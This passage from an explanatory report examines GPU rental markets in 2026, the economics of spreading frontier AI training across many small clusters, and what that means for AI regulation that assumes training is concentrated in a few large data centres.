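The break-even example unrealistically assumes that the last pool costs no more than the first. Suppose 300 suitable pools are on the market, and the lowest rents their owners would accept are spread evenly from $1 to $4. A developer who needs ten pools can rent them for $1.10 or less, but one who needs 283 has to satisfy an owner who wants $3.83. If the owners find out what others are getting, they will all ask for about that much. A developer who needed 1,111 pools could not find enough.

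*What does a B300 cost?*, by computedesk, describes a market in which buyers and sellers do not know what others paid, so prices for the same chip vary widely. A discreet buyer might therefore rent many pools cheaply before other owners noticed. But the same secrecy makes it slow to find hundreds of pools and negotiate for each one, and the first pools would sit idle, at full rent, until the last ones were ready.

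When demand used up the spare capacity in early 2026, one-year H100 rents rose by almost 40% and hourly rentals sold out. SemiAnalysis argued that such rises lead to further rises, because clouds that expect higher prices rush to buy hardware and drive up its cost. In November, SpaceX priced 50,000 H200s well below the market to find new tenants. A scattered run of Grok 4's size would need nearly three times that many GPUs if scattering carried no penalty, and eleven times as many under Epoch AI's rule.

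If scattered training worked well at the frontier, the discount on small clusters would also shrink. Small clusters are cheaper than large ones only when few buyers can use them for large jobs. The largest developers could adopt the method too, and they would bid for the same pools. Small-cluster rents would rise and large-cluster rents would probably fall, until the gap just covered the extra cost of linking the pools. The first developer to make the method work might save a lot of money, but later ones would save much less.

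### Who gains from cheap pools

Surplus GPUs most clearly benefit people who need only one pool. Renting 512 H100s for 100 days at $2.74 an hour each costs about $3.4 million. In a well-run job they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. That is plenty for a university group or start-up to train a medium-sized model or adapt an existing one.

Joining a few pools can also save money. If small pools rent for $2.74, a large cluster rents for $5, and links and staff add 5 cents, the penalty under Epoch AI's rule cancels out the discount at about 20 pools. Those 20 pools, with some 10,000 GPUs, could complete a run about the size of GPT-4's in 100 days. Developers who use fewer pools would save money, provided they lose few hours. Companies like those Baker described, which want at least 1,024 GPUs and cannot find them in one place, may benefit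 most. They could join two pools of 512 with little or no penalty.

Small pools of outside GPUs can also help frontier training by taking other work off a large cluster. Answering users' questions, like generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, can be spread over many separate clusters. On 5 December, Musk publicly asked to rent GB300s to run the Grok chatbot, so that SpaceX could use all of Colossus 2's unrented capacity for training (自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026) also reported the request). He would accept only machines that were already running and had good software support and physical security.

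### Rules that assume concentrated computing

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training taking place in a few large data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies. Kryś and colleagues examined how new training methods affect that assumption. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and nobody has overall control. Policy discussions often confuse the two.

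In their view, distributed training mainly helps the largest companies, which can use it to get around limits on the electricity available at one site. Decentralised training would be harder to oversee, because there might be no single organisation to hold responsible and no obvious way to shut a run down. They said that no training network was yet fully decentralised. They also said decentralised training could have benefits, such as wider access to AI and less concentration of power.

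Kryś and colleagues concluded that the amount of computing still matters, because these methods change how developers can combine chips but not how many they need. They expected the largest companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful. The break-even example supports their conclusion about computing, since under most estimates of the penalty, a scattered frontier run would need several times as many chips as a run in one place.

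The paper also called for a precise estimate of how much computing power consumers' GPUs and small or medium-sized clusters could supply together. The 2026 market records do not provide one, because they cover prices and the largest contracts but not how many small pools exist or how much of the time they sit idle.
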